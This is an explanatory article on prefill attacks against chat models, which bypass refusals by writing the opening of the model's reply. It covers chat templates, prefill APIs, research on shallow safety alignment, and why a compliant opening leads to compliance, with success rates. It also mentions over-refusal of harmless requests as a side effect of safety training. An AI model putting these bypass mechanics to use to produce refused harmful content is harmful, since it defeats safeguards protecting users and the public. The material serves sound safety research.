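# Prefill attacks: bypassing a language model's refusals by writing the start of its reply

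## What prefilling is and how it becomes an attack

A prefill attack is a way to get a chat model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The attacker writes the start of the model's reply, typically an agreement to help, and has the model continue from there. The attacker doesn't disguise the request or try to persuade the model to answer it.

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama are large language models. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus, then train them further to hold a conversation. Part of that further training teaches them to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware or a weapon. A jailbreak is any technique that gets round a refusal. Most published jailbreaks manipulate the prompt, which is the text the user sends, but in a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply.

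A prefill is text that the caller (the person or program sending the request) places at the start of the model's reply for the model to continue. Most prefills have nothing to do with attacks. Using one to bypass a model's refusals goes by several names. *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023), one of the earliest accounts, calls it "priming". *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls it an "output prefix attack". Others call it "sockpuppeting", after the fake online accounts people create to agree with themselves, but *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) uses that word only for a variant in which an optimisation algorithm chooses the prefill.

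### One token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given any sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The surrounding software draws a token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until a token comes up that marks the end of the reply. Write *x* for the conversation so far and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply. The software then draws the *t*-th reply token from

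$$P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *M* is the model and *y*₍<ₜ₎ stands for all the reply tokens already in place.

This expression contains no information about where the earlier tokens came from. The model computes the same distribution whether it generated them or someone typed them in, and the attack depends entirely on this.

A language model only extends text, but it can take part in a conversation because the conversation is formatted as text. "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens", according to *Chat templates*, a page of the programming guide from Hugging Face, which runs the main public repository of downloadable models. A chat template is the markup that turns a conversation into one such sequence and marks who is speaking.

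In a harmless exchange from the same guide, a user says hello, the model says it is nice to meet them, and the user asks whether they can ask a question. A program stores this as a list of three messages, each with a role (user or assistant) and some content. The template turns the list into a single string, placing each message between a marker that opens that role's turn and a marker that closes it. If the string stopped there, the model would have no sign that it was the assistant's turn, and it might well carry on writing the user's message. So the software ends the string with the marker that opens an assistant turn, called the assistant header, and the tokens that follow it are the reply.

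The markers are a convention and vary from model to model. Hugging Face shows two chat models, fine-tuned from the same base model, that use quite different markers. The arrangement was especially easy to see in an interface that Anthropic has since deprecated. The caller supplied the conversation as one raw string, with "Human" or "Assistant" in front of each turn, and the string ended with "Assistant" and a colon.

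### Fixing the opening

To prefill a reply, the caller puts text after the assistant header and leaves off the marker that would end the turn. The model then continues the unfinished message. In Hugging Face's software library, one setting strips the end marker from the last message. One of the library's standard tools applies this setting automatically whenever the last message has the assistant role.

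Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, give the formal definition. In normal use the software draws the first reply token from *P*ₘ(· | *x*) and goes on from there. In a prefill attack the attacker imposes the first *k* tokens, a fixed sequence ŷ₁:ₖ, and sampling starts one position later:

$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

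*J-Anchor* (2026) describes the same thing by position, numbering the tokens of the whole sequence from 0. The assistant header's role token is at position *a*, the reply begins at *p*, and the first token the model chooses itself is at *p* + *k*, with 0 < *a* < *p* < *p* + *k*. The attacker writes the *k* tokens before that, starting at *p*. A short prefill may be only an agreeable opening phrase, while a deep prefill runs to several sentences or already contains part of the answer.

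A prefill changes where the model starts generating its reply to [harmful request]. Without a prefill, the sequence ends at the assistant header, where safety training has taught the model to put most of its probability on tokens that begin a refusal. The software draws one of them, and the next tokens complete an apology. With a prefill, the sequence ends after [sentence agreeing to the request], which is past the point where the model would usually have started to refuse. The model now continues from an agreement, and Struppek and colleagues note that refusal tokens are much less likely there.

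The probabilities for the next token depend strongly on the few tokens just before it, as an experiment unrelated to attacks shows. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) measured how much probability Google's small Gemma3-4B model gave to each of two possible answers when a picture and a text disagreed. At the very start of the reply, the two candidate tokens had a median combined probability of about 3 in 100 million. With the words "The answer is" already in place, the median over the 90 test examples rose to 0.595. Much of this increase is a matter of form, since Gemma3 usually opens with a capital letter and the candidates were in lower case, so it doesn't show that the model's answer changed.

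### What the attacker needs

Vega and colleagues' threat model, meaning their assumption about what an attacker can do, is that the attacker can get the model's next-token prediction for any input. The attacker must be able to control the whole input, including the start of the model's reply, but doesn't need to see inside the model, change its weights (the numerical parameters that training sets) or compute gradients through it.

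Earlier work assumed that the attacker had less access. In the well-known attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, the attacker can write only in the user's slot, with fixed markup on both sides, and must search for a string of characters that makes the model likely to begin by agreeing. An attacker who can also write after the assistant header can skip this search and write the agreement by hand. Vega and colleagues estimated that the search can take one to two hours per request, while a person could write the agreement in under a minute.

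An attacker can get this kind of access in two ways. The first is to run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download. Whoever runs the model controls its input, so a prefill is always possible. The second is to use an API, the interface through which a program sends requests to a model on someone else's computers, if that API will continue a partial reply. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis include both routes in their threat model and report that several hosted providers offer the second. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, documents the feature as *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*. The caller gives the last message the assistant role and sets a flag, and the model completes the message. Other providers forbid prefilling, and Anthropic has withdrawn it from its newer models.

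So a model's exposure to prefill attacks depends at least as much on the interface as on the model itself. Vega and colleagues point out that an application is protected if it runs an open-weight model on its own server and puts users' text only in the user's slot. A closed model is exposed if its API accepts prefills.

### What prefilling is for

Developers had good reasons to want this feature. An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommends it for getting replies in a fixed format such as JSON, a notation for structured data that other programs can read. If the reply already starts with an opening curly bracket, the model skips its usual introduction and writes the data. The guide also suggests starting a reply with a character's name in square brackets to keep the model in role through a long story. DeepSeek's example starts the reply with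 the mark that opens a block of Python code and tells the software to stop at the mark that closes it, so the caller receives only code. Huawei Cloud shows the same request for a sorting function with and without prefilling, using the start of the function's first line as the prefill.

Researchers also use prefills. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had models rewrite people's comments on political topics and prefilled each reply with a fixed opening to control its format.

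Anthropic's older guide has another, harmless example in which the user asks Claude for its favourite colour. The prefill says that Claude has no favourite, picks green anyway, and ends at the word "because". Since the prefill has already started the answer and chosen the colour, the model only has to supply the reasons. A prefill attack works the same way, but with a request the model would otherwise refuse.

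The two uses are most alike when a prefill is used to get past over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which is a common side effect of safety training. For example, a nurse who asks about a lethal dose in order to avoid it may be refused, which protects nobody. A more recent guide, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, lists steering around "unnecessary refusals" among the things callers used prefills for. The technique is the same as in the attack, and whether it counts as one depends on whether the refusal was right.

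### Asking for an opening is different

A caller who can't write the start of the reply can still ask for a particular opening in the prompt. The study of political comments did this with models that reason at length before answering, instead of adding the opening itself. This may work well enough for harmless formatting, but it is a far weaker way to get past a refusal, because the instruction is part of *x* and the model still chooses its first token, so it can still refuse.

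Wang and colleagues measured how much the position of the text matters. For each harmful request, they created a short passage that restated the request inside an agreeable opening, and put it either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the reply. Both versions contain the same words in the same order, except that the assistant header moves from after the passage to before it. On a set of 100 harmful requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, the attack succeeded 2% of the time with the passage in the user's message and 69% with it in the reply. Asking for an agreeable opening in the prompt succeeded 4% of the time, though this is a less direct comparison because the wording also differed.

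### Forging earlier turns is different too

An attacker can also invent a complete assistant message from earlier in the conversation. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes an attack in which the forged history shows the assistant discussing a sensitive subject and offering to go into detail. The attacker's real message just accepts the offer. This works because many services don't store the conversation between requests. The client sends the whole history each time, and the service accepts it without checking. Russinovich and Salem tried 11 sensitive tasks, with up to five attempts at each, and the attack worked on most of the tasks for most of the models. It failed on all of them for the Llama-2 models.

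Unlike a prefill, a forged turn ends with a closing marker. The model then starts a new reply under a new header and generates the first token itself, so the forged turn works only if what the model seems to have said earlier influences that reply. A prefill supplies the first token of the reply. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) used both methods for a benign purpose, getting a model to confess to a hidden goal. It calls them the "prefilled turn" and the "prefilled response", and treats the prefilled turn as the weaker of the two. In its tests on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the prefilled turn recovered none of the details of the hidden goal.

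The weaker attack can still do harm, as Russinovich and Salem's results show. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) compares putting material in a single user message with spreading the same material over invented earlier turns, and concludes that the turns themselves lead the model to write as if it had already agreed. The distinction also matters in practice, because a service can reject prefills on the last turn and still accept assistant messages elsewhere in the history, as Anthropic does with its newer models.

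### Counting successes

Researchers measure an attack's strength by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack produces a reply that a judge considers harmful. The judge may be a person, a list of telltale phrases or, most often now, another language model. An ASR means little unless the reader knows which kind of judge was used and how many attempts the attacker had.

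The judge matters because partial answers are common. A model may start to answer, then apologise and stop. Vega and colleagues counted such a reply as harmful if it had already given anything substantial, because an attacker doesn't mind an apology at the end. Llama Guard, the classifier they used as an automatic judge, marked as safe about a third of the replies that one of them labelled harmful by hand. It seemed to rely too much on apologetic phrases. They also warn that a harmful reply isn't necessarily a good answer. Some of their successes were vague, and some may have been wrong.

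Struppek and colleagues set a stricter bar. One of their two judges scores each reply from 0 to 5 for how far it would help somebody do harm, which they rescale to a number *h* between 0 and 1. The other gives a plain yes or no. A reply counts only if *h* is at least 0.8 on both. They then allow the attacker many tries. For each request *r* in their set *R* they have 23 kinds of prefill, *a*, with five variants, *v*, of each, and their most generous measure counts a request as broken if any of the 115 attempts works:

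$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{any}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_{a,v} h(r,a,v) \ge 0.8\right]$$

A second measure, ASR_best, is the success rate of the single most effective kind of prefill, still with five variants. It can be much lower than ASR_any. If each kind of prefill worked on a different half of the requests, ASR_best would be 50% while ASR_any could reach 100%.

Some models will produce something harmful in 115 attempts even without a prefill, so Struppek and colleagues also ran each request 115 times without one. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) builds that comparison into its metric, the prefill attack rate, which is the probability of compliance with the prefill minus the probability without it. A model that complies 70% of the time under attack and 10% of the time otherwise scores 60 points. One that complies 70% of the time either way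 scores zero because the prefill made no difference, so a low score doesn't show that a model is safe.

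## Why refusals depend on the first few tokens

The usual explanation for why prefill attacks work is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. If it changed how a model writes every part of a harmful answer, supplying the first few words wouldn't help an attacker much. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this problem shallow safety alignment and set out the evidence for it in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. "Alignment" here means the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

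Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the idea had forerunners. Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that alignment training changes little more than the format of a model's replies. Lin and colleagues found that aligned and unaligned models differ less as a reply gets longer, though they didn't focus on harmful requests.

### Evidence from Llama-2 and Gemma

Qi and colleagues studied open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters from two families, Meta's Llama-2 and Google's Gemma. The developers release each model in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version, also trained in conversation and refusal. Comparing the two shows what that additional training changed. The researchers tested the models on 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

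The aligned models nearly always refused in stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

Qi and colleagues then did the reverse of a prefill attack by prefilling phrases like these into the replies of the base models. Without a prefill, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. Starting its reply with "I apologize" cut that to 14.4%, and "I apologize, but I cannot" cut it to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, the three figures were 85.4%, 14.1% and 1.0%. The aligned Llama-2 and Gemma models scored 0% and 2.1% respectively with no prefill, so on this test the five-word prefill reduced harmful replies about as much as safety training did. The likely reason is that base models have already learned from the many refusals in ordinary text that a sentence that starts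 by declining rarely goes on to give full instructions.

Safety training could therefore produce an excellent score just by making a refusal phrase the most likely opening, while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour as it was. The experiment with the base models shows only that this shortcut exists. To find out whether the developers' training had worked this way, Qi and colleagues measured how much the aligned model's predictions differed from the base model's at each position in a reply.

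Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to express how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two distributions *P* and *Q* over the possible next tokens *v*, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The divergence is the average of log(*P*/*Q*) over tokens drawn from *P*. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows when *P* gives high probability to tokens that have low probability under *Q*. For example, a vocabulary might have two tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 2.2. If the aligned model gives 0.5 to each and the base model gives them 0.45 and 0.55, it is about 0.005.

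To get text on which to compare the models, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions. Call the request *x* and the harmful answer *h*. At each position *t* they gave both models the request and the first *t* − 1 tokens of the answer, and computed

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<t}) \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<t})\big)$$

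At the fifth position, for example, four harmful tokens are already in place. The curve therefore shows how much of safety training's effect remains after a prefill of each length. In both families, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later.

Qi and colleagues then used the same harmful answers as prefills. The attack success rate on the aligned models was near zero without a prefill and rose quickly to over 50% as more tokens were prefilled. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40, so most of the rise came from the first five tokens. The rate levelled off well below 100%, which suggests that the model still has some defence after the first few tokens, although some of the failed attacks may have produced harmful replies that were too thin to score a 5.

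### A small risk that one token can make large

The arithmetic of a reply explains how a model can look safe and still be this easy to attack. The probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of everything after it:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that safety training has reduced the first factor to 0.001 but left the second at 0.9. The product is 0.0009, or about one harmful answer in 1,100 attempts, so a developer who tests the model by sending it requests will be satisfied. A prefill supplies *h*₁, which removes the first factor and raises the probability of a harmful answer to 0.9.

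Another model could reach the same total with both factors at 0.03. The two models would look the same in an ordinary test, because each produces the harmful answer 0.09% of the time. But when the first token is prefilled, the second model gives the harmful answer only 3% of the time. Qi and colleagues call alignment deep if the probability of the remainder stays low however many harmful tokens come before it. They also tried to train a model towards this, using examples that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal.

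### Other attacks on the same opening

Prefilling removes the first factor, but an attacker who can't write in the model's reply can still try to raise it. Zou and colleagues do this by searching for strings known as adversarial suffixes. The search targets a short agreeable opening, which is much easier to elicit than a complete harmful answer, and the attacker relies on the model to continue. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this attack succeeded for 36.5% of the 330 requests.

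An attacker can also repeat the same request many times. If each reply has a 0.001 probability of starting with *h*₁, a thousand replies have about a 63% chance of including at least one that does. Changing the sampling settings to produce unlikely tokens more often raises this chance, and an attack of this kind succeeded for 54.9% of the requests.

Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, is more drastic because it changes the model's weights. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Six weight updates raised the attack's success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. They then modified the training objective to penalise these changes strongly at the first five positions and weakly afterwards. The same attack then had a success rate of 4.6%, against 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning.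 Protecting five positions was enough to preserve most of the model's refusals, which is stronger evidence than the KL curve because it comes from an intervention.

### How training produces shallow refusals

Developers train models on whole replies, so it isn't obvious why the effect of safety training is concentrated at the start. Qi and colleagues offer an explanation for each of the two main kinds of safety training.

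In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. People writing example refusals decline from the first word, since it would be strange to write half of a harmful answer and then decline. The examples therefore don't include refusals that come after a harmful opening.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces its own replies, and a reward based on people's preferences determines which become more likely. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening. With the numbers above, only about ten of every 10,000 sampled replies would start with *h*₁, and the model could learn how to recover from it only from those ten.

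Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns this reasoning into a theorem about gradients, the quantities that determine how training changes each weight. Let *H*ₜ be the expected harm of the finished reply once its first *t* tokens are in place. Young breaks the harm of a reply into the changes in *H*ₜ from one token to the next. When the model draws token *t*, the earlier changes are already fixed and the later ones average out to zero, so only the change at *t* affects what training learns about that choice. The contribution of position *t* to the gradient is

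$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(H_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The second term inside the covariance is the direction in which to move the weights *θ* to make token *yₜ* more likely. The covariance is large, and gives training a signal, if some choices of *yₜ* lead to more harm than others, but it is zero if every choice leads to the same expected harm.

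At the first position of a reply to [harmful request], a refusing token might lead to an expected harm of 0 and an agreeing token to 0.9, a difference that gives training a strong signal. After that, nearly every next token leads to the same expected harm, 0 if the reply began by refusing and 0.9 if it began by agreeing, so there is little left to learn. Young calls the point where the opening tokens have settled the outcome the "harm horizon", and proves that positions beyond it contribute nothing to the harm gradient. The formula also averages over openings that the model itself produces, so a rare harmful opening would have little weight even if there were something to learn after it.

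Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard objective, and that better optimisation or more data won't change this. The proof holds only under its assumptions, and there are no experiments. It treats harm as a known function of the finished reply, although developers can only estimate it, and it considers one request at a time. Real replies also may not have a sharp horizon. For that case, Young proves that the gradient shrinks as a token's influence on harm shrinks.

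*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, which covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Supervised training raises the probability *p* of each token in an example, and its push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. A base model already predicts the rest of a refusal fairly well from the first few words, so the later tokens get only a small push and most of the change goes to the tokens that start the refusal.

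The measurements fit a weaker version of this argument. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each with one refusal and one harmful answer, and measured the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave each successive token. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off. But the proof assumes that they approach 1, whereas Lyu and colleagues argue that their values of around 0.5 are already high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would work equally well. At 0.5, the training signal is half its full strength, so the model would learn less at later positions but would still learn.

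*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) offers a looser explanation. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights used to process them receive a training signal from many parts of the reply, while a late token contributes little signal beyond that from its own prediction. The data may add to the effect, since *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues) found that the features distinguishing preferred replies are often concentrated in their early tokens.

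### Can ordinary training go deeper?

One experiment counts against the broad form of Young's claim that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, started from versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B without refusals, so that any safety would come from their own training. They trained one copy of each model with standard DPO, using the examples in random order. They trained another copy with the same loss, but sorted the examples from easy to hard in three stages. After each stage, they also replaced the reference model, the fixed copy against which DPO measures change.

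To measure depth, they ran the models over 200 unsafe replies and computed how much less likely each token had become:

$$\delta(t) = \log P_{\text{unaligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A positive value means that training suppressed the unsafe token. Between positions 20 and 100, the average over the three models was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after the staged version, so both methods had an effect far into the reply.

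Young has a reply to at least the first of those findings. These models are transformers, which use the same weights at every position, so when training changes the weights to alter the first token, it also alters later predictions. Young predicts that these later changes are unrelated to harm and don't make the model more likely to recover. If so, an aligned model could differ from its base model throughout a harmful reply and still complete it. Detecting deep alignment would therefore require measuring the chance of a refusal at each position as well as the divergence from the base model.

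In Kumar and colleagues' results, the success rate of prefill attacks fell on all three models, with the largest drop on Qwen3-8B, from 60.0% to 23.5%. This suggests that the late changes were more than a side effect. The results are compatible with the theorem, which assumes that the model learns from its own samples and stays close to a fixed base model. DPO instead learns from fixed pairs, and the rejected reply in each pair is harmful text that may be hundreds of tokens long. However, developers use DPO for safety training, and Young presents the theorem as covering it. The evidence supports the narrower claim that standard training tends to produce shallow refusals unless something in the data or the procedure counteracts this.

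### Newer models

Researchers have found the same pattern in some successors to Llama-2 and the first Gemma. Bach and colleagues compared the aligned and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B on harmful replies and found a KL divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 later, so the two versions differ most at the start of a reply but still differ afterwards. When they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned one did, as the model was writing, the success rate of a four-token prefill fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. This supports the idea that the attack exploits leftover base-model behaviour.

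*FalseReject* (2025) compared official releases from three model families with versions trained for the study on structured reasoning about borderline requests. The official releases showed much lower divergence beyond the first five tokens. The test concerned over-refusal, so it is weaker evidence about plainly harmful requests.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that reasons before it answers, with a copy of itself that had a safety instruction in its prompt. Over 500 harmful examples, the divergence between the two spiked within the first 10 tokens and declined after position 30. The largest gaps were at agreeable openers and at formatting marks such as those for a title or bold type. Qi and colleagues measured the effect of training instead of the effect of an instruction,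 but both results place the choice between refusing and complying in the first few tokens.

The position of that choice can move. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current models as shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense, but it reports a different pattern for a model trained to assess a conversation before answering. The divergence was spread over the assessment rather than concentrated in the reply's first tokens. It peaked near the token that states the decision, then faded.

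Some later work examines whether safety behaviour is concentrated in a few parts of the network, as well as in the first few tokens of a reply. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites findings that 50 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, govern safety behaviour in Llama models, and that disabling a single neuron can be enough to bypass it. Even if refusals depend on the first few tokens, the model may still represent content as harmful later in the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that assistant-header tokens inserted deep into a harmful reply still carry a clear internal signal that the content is harmful.

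Researchers disagree about how far these findings generalise. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls alignment through post-training "fundamentally shallow", while *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, says the evidence is compatible with the hypothesis "in selected models and settings". The survey's wording fits the experiments better. Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is not the whole problem, because a short harmful passage can redirect a reply even after a long refusal.

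Bach, Fu and Kumar and their colleagues experimented on open-weight models with between 0.6 and 9 billion parameters. For the largest closed models, the account is still an inference, because plotting the divergence requires next-token probabilities from both the aligned model and its base version, and outsiders can't access the base versions. They can only test whether a prefill works, where the API accepts one.

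## Why a compliant opening usually leads to a compliant answer

After a compliant prefill, the model can still refuse at any token, for example by writing "but I can't do that". It usually continues with the answer instead. Shallow safety training explains why developers leave this gap, but not how the prefill makes the model continue.

The software feeds the request and the prefill into the model together. For every token, each layer of the model computes a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. When the model produces a new token, it draws on the hidden states of earlier tokens through attention, which gives each earlier token a weight. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the prefill can change what the model computes after the request but not the hidden states for the request itself. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, points out that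 any sign of harm in those states is therefore identical with and without the attack.

### A prefill filters the model's possible replies

Without a prefill, a model gives each possible reply *y* to a request *x* some probability, *P*ₘ(*y* | *x*). Arif, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *One Word at a Time*, use Bayes' rule to work out how a prefill *p* changes these probabilities. They give each reply a weight for how compatible it is with the prefill:

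$$w(y) = P_M(p \mid x, y)$$

A complete reply either begins with the prefill or doesn't, so this weight is 1 or 0. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each reply once the prefill is in place:

$$P_M(y \mid x, p) = \frac{P_M(y \mid x)\,w(y)}{\sum_{y'} P_M(y' \mid x)\,w(y')}$$

The denominator is the probability that the model would have opened with those words by itself. To get the probability of a harmful reply, add up the left-hand side over all the harmful replies. Let *α* be the share of replies that are harmful without a prefill, *w̄*_H the fraction of harmful replies that begin with *p*, and *w̄*_S the fraction of safe replies that do. The result is

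$$P_M(\text{harmful} \mid x, p) = \frac{\alpha\,\bar w_H}{\alpha\,\bar w_H + (1-\alpha)\,\bar w_S}$$

Using a prefill is like sending the request many times without one and keeping only the replies that begin with the chosen words. The comparison is exact if the software samples from the model's full distribution, but not if it always picks the most likely token.

Suppose a model would give a harmful reply one time in 1,000, and the attacker's opening begins half of the harmful replies but only one in 10,000 of the safe ones. Out of 10 million replies, 10,000 are harmful, and 5,000 of those begin with the opening. Of the 9,990,000 safe replies, 999 do. The prefill restricts the model to these 5,999 replies, of which 5,000, or 83%, are harmful.

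Suppose that training makes one safe reply in 1,000 begin with the same opening and then recover. That gives 9,990 safe replies with the opening, so the harmful share of replies that begin this way falls to 5,000 out of 14,990, or about 33%. Without a prefill, the model is no safer, since it still gives a harmful reply one time in 1,000. Training could also reduce the harmful share to about 33% without making the opening more common. If it turned 3,000 of the 5,000 harmful replies into refusals after the opening, 2,000 out of 5,999 would remain harmful.

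According to the formula, a prefill raises the harmful share only if *w̄*_H is larger than *w̄*_S, meaning that the opening is more common among harmful replies than among safe ones. Kwon tried a noncommittal opening that only acknowledged the request and could just as easily introduce a refusal. The model complied with 29 of 70 harmful requests after this opening, and with 97 of 100 after a clearly agreeable one.

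However, Bayes' rule takes the frequencies as given, so it doesn't explain why there are so few recoveries (the 999 safe replies in the example). One reason is that safety training seldom includes a refusal after a harmful opening. Another is probably that in ordinary text, someone who starts to explain something usually continues. For a long prefill that the model would almost never write itself, both frequencies are tiny, and their ratio depends on how the model generalises to text unlike anything it produced in training.

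### Openings that stop mid-sentence

How easily a model can still refuse also depends on where the prefill ends. Vega and colleagues compared a plain sentence of agreement with a prefill that added the first few words of the answer and stopped mid-sentence. They reasoned that it would be difficult for the model to backtrack from the second. If a harmless reply stops at "Step 1: preheat the", nearly every natural continuation names something to preheat, whereas after a full stop the next sentence could easily be an apology.

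On Llama-2-7B, one researcher who read the replies judged that the plain agreement succeeded for 35.3% of requests and the unfinished sentence for 90.9%. On Llama-2-13B, with Llama Guard as the judge, the rate rose from 22.9% to 51.1%. It rose by less than one percentage point on two Vicuna models, where the plain agreement already worked about 85% of the time. These results fit the reasoning but don't test it separately, because the unfinished prefill was also longer and had already begun to give the answer.

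### Is there a drive to stay consistent?

Vega and colleagues took their idea about backtracking from *Alignment is not sufficient* (Yin, Ding and Liu, 2023), which attributes the effect to a "desire for continuity" in language models. On this view, a model that has begun to agree will supply harmful content to avoid contradicting itself, unless it finds an acceptable way to change direction. Yin, Ding and Liu thought a line break or the word "I" could provide one. When they made Llama-2-7B-Chat less likely to generate either, it produced harmful information. But this model's refusals nearly always begin with "I", so suppressing that word would make refusals rarer even without a desire for continuity.

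*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) offers a similar explanation. It found that models that refused at first became much more likely to comply as a persistent user kept going. It suggests that a model's earlier compliance "may reinforce that trajectory", but presents this as an interpretation.

Ordinary prediction also produces consistency, because most text is consistent. To show a separate drive toward consistency, researchers would have to find an experimental effect that prediction alone doesn't explain.

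One result suggests that if models have a drive to continue as they began, it is weak. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter coding model after fine-tuning it on harmful examples. For ten harmful requests, the model's initial probability of refusing was between 0.3 and 0.6, and nine of the ten replies began with a refusal and then gave harmful content anyway. This is a small sample from one altered model, but a strong drive to continue as it began should have made the model keep refusing. The result is consistent with Bayes' rule, because after such fine-tuning a refusing opening is no longer good evidence that the rest of the reply will be safe.

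Agreement doesn't seem to be essential either. Kwon gave a model harmful requests with harmless openings, such as an introduction to a fun fact or an agreement to write a poem. The model refused at most 7% of the time, even though the fun-fact opening didn't express agreement. But the poem opening never led to harmful instructions, while the attacker's opening led to them for 47% of requests. So almost any opening that isn't a refusal can prevent one, and its content then influences what the model writes.

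Kwon also ran the most direct test of the two explanations, using base models, which have no safety training. If the prefill's effect depended on something that safety training adds, these models shouldn't show it. The experiment blocked about the first nine new tokens from attending to the prefill, so they couldn't use it directly. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt.

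In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, blocking attention to the prefill reduced the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the share fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% under the control. In the safety-trained 1.5-billion-parameter model, it also fell, from 51% to 18%. Blocking attention later in the reply had almost no effect on any of the three models.

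This is good evidence that the prefill works mainly through ordinary prediction. Safety training seems to change what the model does once the prefill loses its influence. The base model's answer became incoherent, whereas the safety-trained model sometimes went back to refusing, with its refusal rate rising from 3% to 24%. When the block took probability away from the harmful continuation, 24% of it went to refusal tokens in the safety-trained model and 3% in the base model. Safety training therefore adds a small tendency to refuse, but Kwon couldn't determine whether the prefill actively suppresses it.

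The test has limits. The block can't affect the first new token, which the model predicts from the last token of the prefill, and even with the block, most of the safety-trained model's replies didn't become refusals. Kwon is the only author, and most of the experiments used models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. On the safety-trained 7-billion-parameter model, the block again reduced harmful content but didn't clearly restore refusals.

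### What the hidden states show

A model can complete a harmful answer even though its hidden states clearly indicate that the request is harmful. Researchers detect this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text from the hidden states. Kwon's probe, applied to the last token of the request, gave an average harm score of 0.975 to requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered under attack, 0.966 to requests it refused when not attacked, and 0.055 to harmless requests. A failure to encode the harm therefore doesn't explain why the model complied.

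*Any-Depth Alignment* looked for the same kind of information later in the reply. It took harmful and harmless conversations, cut each reply at 500 tokens, and recorded hidden states every 25 tokens. At each of these points, it read the hidden states both at the last token the model had written and at an assistant header inserted there, as if a new reply were about to begin. Probes on the inserted header classified the conversations with over 99.5% accuracy across several model families. Probes on the last written token did consistently and substantially worse.

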